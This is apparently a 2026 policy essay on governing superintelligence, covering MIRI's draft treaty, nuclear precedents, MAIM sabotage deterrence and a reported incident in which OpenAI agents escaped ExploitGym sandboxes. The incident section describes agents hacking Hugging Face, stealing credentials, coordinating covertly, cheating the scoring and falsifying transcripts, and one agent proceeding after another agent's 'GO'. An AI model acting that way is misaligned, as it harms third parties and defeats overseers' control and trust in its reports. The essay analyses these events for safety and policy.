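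Nobody knows which row is right. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, with an uncertainty range from roughly 1.8-fold to a little over fivefold. They measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as skill at hacking or biology. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in December 2025 that the rate might be 60-fold for matching capabilities that someone else has already achieved. Extending that rate over three years, as the last row does, is rash, but the row shows how much the result depends on the estimate.

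Even a correct average could mislead an inspector. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A treaty body might see little change for two years and then find its limit out of date within months. However, the last two rows may be too pessimistic, because some improvements work well only at large scale and 16 H100s have too little memory to train the biggest models.

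An agency could respond by lowering the limit every year, but it would then have to find and inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think anyone should monitor those. They conclude that a treaty has to slow the research itself.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Their draft is a ban rather than a system that permits work under inspection. They think it could last decades, because it would end only once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years (alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what people want).

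The United States and China would form an Executive Council that could make new decisions only if both countries agreed. A technical body would handle inspections and adjust the rules. In an emergency, its head could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The treaty would ban training any new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations. This is slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the ban would cover training that companies were already doing in 2025. Between 50 and 100 existing models were above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using them, but couldn't train them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations. For a new run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors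 at the site. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and would update their registers every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could keep using their AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any. This is the draft's version of the NPT bargain, although many members already have the access to chips that it offers.

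The most unusual part is the research ban, which would cover better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them through interviews, employment records and auditors inside companies. But about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences, and a breakthrough in a different kind of AI might take only a few people with ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses this problem but leaves open where the boundary of forbidden research should lie. Without that boundary, researchers who want to comply can't know whether an idea is legal, and those who violate the ban can use the uncertainty as an excuse.

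Under the MIRI draft, whistleblowers would get asylum, and any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if the Council first approved the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, has a stronger rule: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. No government has ever requested one. The MIRI draft partly makes up for its weaker rule by having the two powers share inspection data and run their own intelligence efforts, but a country that blocked an inspection would still be obeying the rules.

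If a government or company appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate, and the Council would review each attack afterwards. But either of the two powers with a veto could block a finding that its own attack had been unnecessary. A nuclear-armed country also seems unlikely to keep a promise not to respond to an airstrike on its territory.

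Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets, and create powers that a government could misuse. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. In April 2026, their team asked whether covert training spread over many sites could undermine such a treaty. They are less convincing about how the treaty would end. A government that suspected a secret project might conclude that it had to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first, and they concede that leaders could face this choice.

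### How well did the nuclear system work?

All these proposals assume that the nuclear system is worth copying. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that people overstate its success. The essay says that cost, domestic politics and pressure from the superpowers achieved much of what people attribute to international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after the United States offered protection and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. Even China and France, two of the five countries that the NPT lets keep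 their weapons, joined the treaty only in 1992.

The essay also warns against treating 81 years without nuclear war as proof of good management. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

The cases don't all support the argument equally well. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they don't show that it fails to restrain its members, although a treaty is limited if the most determined countries can decline to sign it. The essay credits Israeli airstrikes with destroying Iraq's programme, but Iraq expanded its secret work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and the programme ended only after the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. American pressure and inspection also work together. The United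 States could press an ally much harder once the ally had signed a treaty, and inspectors could confirm that a country had ended its weapons programme, as they did in South Africa.

Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, gives the system more credit, writing that a robust regime has contained nuclear weapons to nine states. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* takes a middle position. It argues that determined countries could usually get the bomb with time and luck, but that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. It still finds useful guidance for AI in the flawed system. If that account is right, an AI treaty should not only detect cheating but also make it slow and expensive enough that few governments try, and make staying out of the race attractive through security guarantees and access to AI.

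Supporters of verification make a similar case for imperfect tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that methods with gaps could still work well in combination. If four independent methods each had an even chance of detecting a secret project, together they would detect it about 94 percent of the time. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, since a military base with its own power station and loyal staff could defeat several at once. But a government considering whether to cheat would still have to worry about all of them.

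Whether partial success is enough depends on what the treaty is supposed to prevent. If the danger is that more countries and criminals gain powerful hacking tools, keeping the number low is valuable, and the world can survive one failure. Four countries outside the NPT have nuclear weapons today, and there has still been no nuclear war. Scher and colleagues consider even a single unauthorised superintelligence comparable to a large-scale thermonuclear war. On their view, a treaty with the NPT's record would end in catastrophe, which is why their draft includes a research ban and airstrikes. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is distant, or that people could control it, would have no reason to accept such measures and could settle for something closer to the existing IAEA.

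Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* treats artificial general intelligence as an information technology. Instead of nuclear precedents, it recommends studying how countries controlled earlier information technologies, or failed to. That history is discouraging for treaty supporters. For example, the United States restricted encryption software as if it were a weapon, then eased the rules in 1996 as the technology spread through ordinary commerce.

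The nuclear treaty system was itself in poor condition by 2026. New START expired that February with no replacement. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. That spring, the NPT review conference failed to agree on a final document, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals and that a more dangerous era lies ahead without new restraints.

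These failures affect how far smaller countries can trust the promises of large powers, though they don't affect the IAEA's ability to count plutonium, and its inspections under the NPT have no expiry date. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly because the five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. A government that watched how those five treated that promise would want a firmer commitment from the United States and China before giving up advanced AI.

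## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its members sabotage a superintelligence project as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments would do this without a treaty, and that fear of sabotage could stop them from racing to build superintelligence. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that MAIM will become "the default regime".

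They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first.

### What made mutual destruction stable

MAD depended on weapons that could survive a surprise attack. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that were very hard to find. If a first strike destroyed 900 of a country's 1,000 warheads, the other 100 could still destroy the attacker's largest cities, so neither side could escape retaliation by striking first.

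A large attack would also have been easy to see and trace. Satellites detected the heat of missile launches, and radar showed where the missiles came from. The line between having weapons and using them was clear too. Each government tolerated thousands of enemy missiles but would have treated a launch against its cities as war.

Finally, neither side could expect to win, because neither could defend its cities. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences and so kept both populations exposed. Cold War planners never fully accepted that a nuclear war was unwinnable, and some kept looking for ways to win one, but no leader was confident enough to try.

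### The steps of MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses to a rival's project. A government would begin with espionage to learn what the rival was building. It could then sabotage the work secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power. The next step would be to attack the data centre with missiles or bombs, which they expect to be unnecessary. The last would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

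They also suggest ways to make this less likely to start a war. Governments should tell each other the steps by which they would escalate and which projects they would attack. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. Inspections, partly by AI systems, could show that a project was harmless. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that governments should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation.

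This last suggestion resembles the 1972 treaty. The superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed, and MAIM would leave data centres exposed in the same way. But data centres are the actual targets under MAIM, whereas nobody under MAD wanted to hit the cities, which were held hostage to deter an attack.

### Deterring construction instead of use

MAD deterred governments from using weapons they already had, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter them from building advanced AI, so it is closer to a preventive strike on a nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, describing MAD as retaliation and MAIM as preemption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think it's unhelpful to criticise MAIM for lacking the features of MAD.

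Basing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of sabotage rather than retaliation answers some objections. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and doesn't have to know who attacked it, because it isn't responding to an attack. But the best evidence for MAIM, the long peace between the superpowers, then no longer supports it, because that peace is evidence about retaliation. The record of preventive strikes is much less encouraging.

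*Superintelligence Strategy* cites some of the history of proposals and attempts to stop nuclear programmes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested after the Second World War that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war to prevent a nuclear arms race. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of AI. It delayed Iran's enrichment programme without ending it. After Israel attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger secret weapons effort, but Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

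Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do. The nearest precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed country's programme is from 1969, when the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had been testing bombs since 1964. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites, and historians still disagree about whether Moscow was serious.

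### How certain the sabotage has to be

A simple calculation shows what MAIM requires. Suppose a government gains $G$ if it builds superintelligence first and loses $C$ if somebody stops it. A rival responds with probability $d$, which covers both noticing the project and deciding to act, and the sabotage works with probability $s$. If holding back is worth zero, racing is worth

$$(1-ds)\,G - ds\,C$$

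on average, so the government holds back only if

$$ds > \frac{G}{G+C}.$$

With $G = 100$ and $C = 50$, the threshold is 0.67. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Case | $G$ | $C$ | $d$ | $s$ | $ds$ | Bar | Deterred? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage is likely and effective | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.67 | Yes |
| The rival often misses the project or holds back | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.67 | No |
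| The sabotage often fails | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | No |
| Being stopped costs little | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 | No |
| The prize is much larger | 500 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 | No |

The calculation assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. If it expects its rival to win as a result, and would lose $L$ if that happened, the threshold for deterrence rises to $(G+L)/(G+C)$. With an $L$ of 30, the threshold is 0.87, and even the sabotage in the table's first row no longer deters. The threat therefore works much better on a government that is confident the same threat is restraining its rival.

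### Would a rival notice in time?

The most common criticism is that $d$, the chance of detection, is too low. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that superintelligence will be harder to detect than the Soviet atomic bomb was, since the first one will leave no radioactive dust. In September 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, which showed that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, but some senior officials still didn't believe it. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

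Hendrycks and his co-authors want to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, the recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, thinks it could take days or weeks.

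Even a slow recursion would have no obvious starting point. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the "salami slicing problem", because a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Events in 2026 support them. Kluth writes that the industry has already entered a phase of recursive self-improvement. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Hendrycks and Khoja would count only a *fully* autonomous recursion, but a foreign intelligence service would then have to find out how much of a company's research its human staff still do, and the company may not know exactly either.

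MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and that a finished model can improve a lot with better tools. A spy can hardly know more than the developers. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could threaten other targets instead, which MIRI considers closer to blackmail.

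In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. It's a fair point that vague threats can work, but attacks on the grid are easier to deter than AI development in one respect. Everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory that automates its research a little more each month could hope to go undetected.

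Vagueness also weakens deterrence because a threat only deters a government that expects to be left alone if it complies. If a rival might mistake an ordinary commercial model for a dangerous one and attack it, the government has less reason to hold back. The rival can raise $d$ by being quicker to attack, but it will then also attack more harmless projects.

### Would sabotage work?

MIRI also thinks $s$ is low. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and watch its performance closely, so they can go back to an earlier copy if hackers corrupt a run. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on chips would have to work against different kinds of equipment at different sites before anyone turned off the power. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, people playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's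 AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. These exercises show what the players and referees found plausible, so they are weak evidence about what a real attack would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In 2025 these were good reasons to think attackers had the advantage. But the companies could improve their security, and they have good reasons to do so apart from MAIM. Measures that keep criminals from stealing a model also make it harder for a foreign government to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously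 unstable.

A government might also be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to consider this before they disabled an American data centre, and even more before they bombed one. They might decide that retaliation was a greater risk than an American superintelligence.

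Covert sabotage partly avoids this problem, because the victim may not know whom to punish. But a secret attack is a poor warning, since a company that blames a software bug for a failed training run will fix the bug and start again.

### What a government loses if somebody stops it

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised what may be the most damaging objection. A government that gives up its project because of a threat loses the project, just as it would if it carried on and a rival destroyed it. In the formula, $C$ is then close to zero and the bar is close to 1, so a government would race unless it was almost certain to fail.

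This is slightly too strong, since a government that gives up early saves the money it would have spent, and might get something in return. But it shows why $C$ can't consist only of ruined chips. With $d = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$, $C$ would have to exceed 122 for a prize of 100. A rival could reach that by also threatening power stations or military bases. MIRI notes that this changes the kind of deterrence. Threatening to make a project fail is deterrence by denial. Threatening to hurt its owner in other ways is deterrence by punishment, and punishment is usually more likely to escalate.

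Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined government. The threat would make that government spend money on protection instead of research, and it might also choose slower, less risky methods. If it refused to talk and fortified its project anyway, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider what to do next. This claim is more modest than saying the threat would deter the government, and more believable. It also describes how a war could start, because a government that fortifies a data centre out of fear looks much the same as one that does it in order to dominate.

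Defenders of MAIM add that critics often blame it for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This is largely right, but it works better as a defence of predicting sabotage than of recommending it, and Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't make clear which it is doing. Someone who recommends preparing for sabotage and leaving data centres exposed has to show that this makes war less likely than the alternatives do.

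### Do governments believe the premise?

MAIM depends on governments believing that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the others. That belief raises $G$, which encourages racing, but it also makes rivals more willing to attack, which raises $d$. A government that doesn't believe this has little reason to race or attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the advantage would be so large, because China might stay only a few months behind, steal the finished model, or keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack by a superintelligence.

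There is some evidence that Beijing is taking the danger more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view, not a change of policy. Its warning is also about losing control of AI, which a government can fear without believing that an American laboratory is about to make China defenceless.

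### The alternatives to MAIM

MIRI would keep the threat of sabotage but apply it much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. Inspectors can see both, so $d$ would be higher. But governments would then be threatening each other over ordinary commercial computing.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack achieves less and leaders have less reason to panic. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals use the part of MAD that MAIM leaves out, the idea that a country able to withstand an attack doesn't have to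 strike first. Their weakness is that a country with a well-protected AI industry could also race with less to fear from an attack, which matters mainly if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage rather than a modest one.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage and hides the state of its AI work. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

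### Scorpions, prisoners and drivers

Commentators in 2026 also used older Cold War metaphors for the AI race. Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle suggest a stalemate. Kluth compares them with three standard games from game theory, which differ in how a player should respond to the other's choice.

| Game | Best move if the rival holds back | Best move if the rival races | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
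| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both race, although both would be better off if neither did |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | One gives way, or both misjudge and crash |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Race | Both hold back if they trust each other, and race if they don't |

*Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, says AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. A government can solve that by making all its companies slow down, but nobody has the same power over the United States and China. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. According to Leia Wang, a scholar quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, China's government saw calls to slow down as an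 American attempt to assert dominance.

This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but players in a stag hunt who don't trust each other would behave the same way. The difference would appear only if one government had good evidence that the other had stopped. It would then stop too if the game were a stag hunt, but speed up if it were a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a stag hunt. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which can be true in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

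Kluth points out that rational players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma can reach stability, as the superpowers did. Suppose each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5. If one betrayal ends all future cooperation, cooperating pays as long as the chance $w$ of another round is at least

$$w = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

Leaders who think superintelligence will settle the contest permanently will set $w$ low as it approaches, so repetition helps least when the stakes are highest.

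Kluth prefers the game of chicken, which he connects with Schelling's enemies in a room full of gasoline. The game also explains a part of MAIM that the formula misses. A threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe, but a government can believably threaten a step that makes war slightly more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Each rung of the sabotage ladder is such a threat, and works only because events might get out of control.

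### Would a stronger China make war less likely?

In the *AI Trilemma* interview, Sebastian Mallaby says parity contained the risk of war between the superpowers and could do so again with AI. MAIM's logic partly supports this view. A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that the motive for sabotage comes from the gap between countries' AI capabilities rather than from how advanced those capabilities are, so China would have less reason to attack if it were nearly equal to the United States.

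The main objection, from the same comment, is that if AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. Two nearly equal countries might then be in more danger than two unequal ones, because each could still hope to win. Nuclear parity was stable because extra warheads stopped mattering once both sides could destroy each other, and AI may have no point at which further gains stop mattering. Mallaby doubts that one model will leave everyone else behind, because armies and companies take a long time to adopt new systems. His view of parity makes most sense if he is right about that.

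His main concern is criminals and terrorists. MAIM offers little protection against them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* treats proliferation as a separate problem. He would give up some chip controls on China if it agreed to help keep dangerous models from spreading.

Kluth thinks the games break down if AI systems become players themselves, because they may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. A threat to bomb a data centre may deter the government that owns it, but it would not deter a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

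## Whether the technology stays under control

A threat of sabotage can restrain a government only if that government controls its own AI. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents for several days. The agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several of its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer intended to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company left out many of the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to see what the models could do without them.

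From 8 July, some agents got around both barriers. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an improvised message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

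Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face found the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed from a talk by OpenAI).

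### What the agents were after

The investigators inferred a motive from the reasoning that models like these write out as they work. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. METR thinks the benchmark's designers had made some tasks impossible by mistake. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the expected answers without doing the work.

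They then assumed that the scoring software would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the break-in didn't improve any scores. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Rebecca Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that the task turned out to be possible, but neither OpenAI's account nor METR's supports that.

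The agents' notes also show that many recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. A few declined. One agent noted that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

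Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, but the falsifications METR found were small tests of a way to fool the scoring software.

METR's conclusions about motive are the best available, but its investigators had to rely on AI systems to read most of the transcripts and couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

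### How the United States controls its bombs

The American military uses the term "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. These demands conflict, because every extra lock that prevents an accident could also stop the weapon from working when somebody needs it.

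The second demand has numerical limits. In ordinary storage and handling, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the proper signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In a plane crash, fire or other accident, the limit is one in a million.

Engineers seal the parts of a nuclear weapon needed for detonation behind a barrier and put two switches in the path through it. Each switch opens only for its own complicated pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. A person has to enter one pattern, and the other usually comes from a sensor that detects the weapon's planned flight. Engineers also add a part that breaks early in a fire or crash, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

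Two switches help most if they fail independently. If each independently fails in one of every thousand accidents, both would fail in only one in a million. But if the same crash can damage both, the figure could be much closer to one in a thousand.

Other measures keep any one person from acting alone. Since the early 1960s the United States has fitted many weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, such a lock needs two different codes at nearly the same time, so nobody can arm the weapon alone. During maintenance, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose crew had to turn two keys at once in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

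Even the military doesn't treat these locks as perfect. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says their purpose is to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Guards therefore have orders to recover a stolen weapon immediately, before a thief can defeat the lock.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One behaved as if it had been released on purpose, with its parachute opening and its trigger mechanisms engaging (Los Angeles Times, *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). Three of its four safety devices failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one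 at Hiroshima.

Both bombs had been in the "safe" position. But the aircraft's break-up set off mechanical actions that normally required a person, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). The impact with the ground then moved one bomb's switch to "armed". A single accident defeated most of the safety devices, which had looked like separate protections.

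The Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock. Another crashed in Spain in 1966, and the flights ended only after a third crash, in Greenland in 1968. The United States thus reached its standard of nuclear surety slowly, after several accidents that could have been much worse.

### Custody and behaviour

"Control" can mean custody, which is about who has the technology and can use it, or behaviour, which is about whether the technology does what its users intend. Codes, guards and the two-person rule protect custody of nuclear weapons. A bomb's behaviour is a problem only in accidents like Goldsboro, because a bomb doesn't move by itself.

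Custody of AI models is already difficult because their weights are so easy to copy, but models can also do harm while their developer has custody of them. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company even though nothing had been stolen and authorized employees were running them. Nuclear weapons don't pose this second problem, because a bomb doesn't pick its own target.

Nuclear safety engineering is harder to apply to AI for the same reason. Engineers can calculate how likely lightning is to open a switch because it could only produce the right electrical pattern by chance. An AI agent tries again when an attempt fails, and in July it also had thousands of others working alongside it. If, for illustration, each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86 percent. In July, one success was enough for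 hundreds of agents because they shared what they found.

Ordinary safeguards could reduce this risk. After the breach, OpenAI tested agents with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models have. With these safeguards, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. If each agent's chance of escape fell by a factor of 100, the same formula would give 2 percent instead of 86 percent.

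The two-person rule is also hard to apply to AI agents. It works because the second person is independent of the first and able to spot an improper act. The agent that paused and then received a "GO" did get a second opinion, but from another agent in the same scheme.

### Agent or tool

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that superintelligence would make ideas about control based on nuclear weapons obsolete. He says international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons and make the final decision to kill. Nuclear weapons fit that assumption because they are tools, but he thinks a superintelligence would be an agent that pursued its own objectives, so it wouldn't matter much which government owned it.

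Miotti expects this because developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and can't fully explain what results. He cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside a model. Meanwhile, companies are making their systems more autonomous, and research on controlling them lags behind. He concludes that governments should prohibit superintelligence altogether.

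Miotti does use the nuclear comparison for enforcement, since building advanced AI, like building a nuclear bomb, takes a large industrial process that other countries can see. His position is consistent because how people build a technology is a separate question from how it behaves afterwards.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, comparable to electricity or the internet in its effects. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, or ability to change the world, and argue that people decide how much power to give it. A company wouldn't normally trust an important job to a system that had failed at minor ones. They also argue that safety doesn't depend on giving a model the right goals, because engineers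 can monitor it, restrict its permissions to what each task needs, and add automatic cut-offs, as they do with other unreliable technology.

Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". The systems at OpenAI were agents in the usual technical sense, but it is less clear whether they had objectives of their own. *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, in the French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, says that an agent doesn't "want" anything and merely optimises. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their assigned tasks and were gathering access and credentials for the group. Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whether or not the agents had objectives of their own.

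### Was it bad management?

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July agents caused an outage. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, although the managers handling the incident hadn't realised that the agents were communicating.

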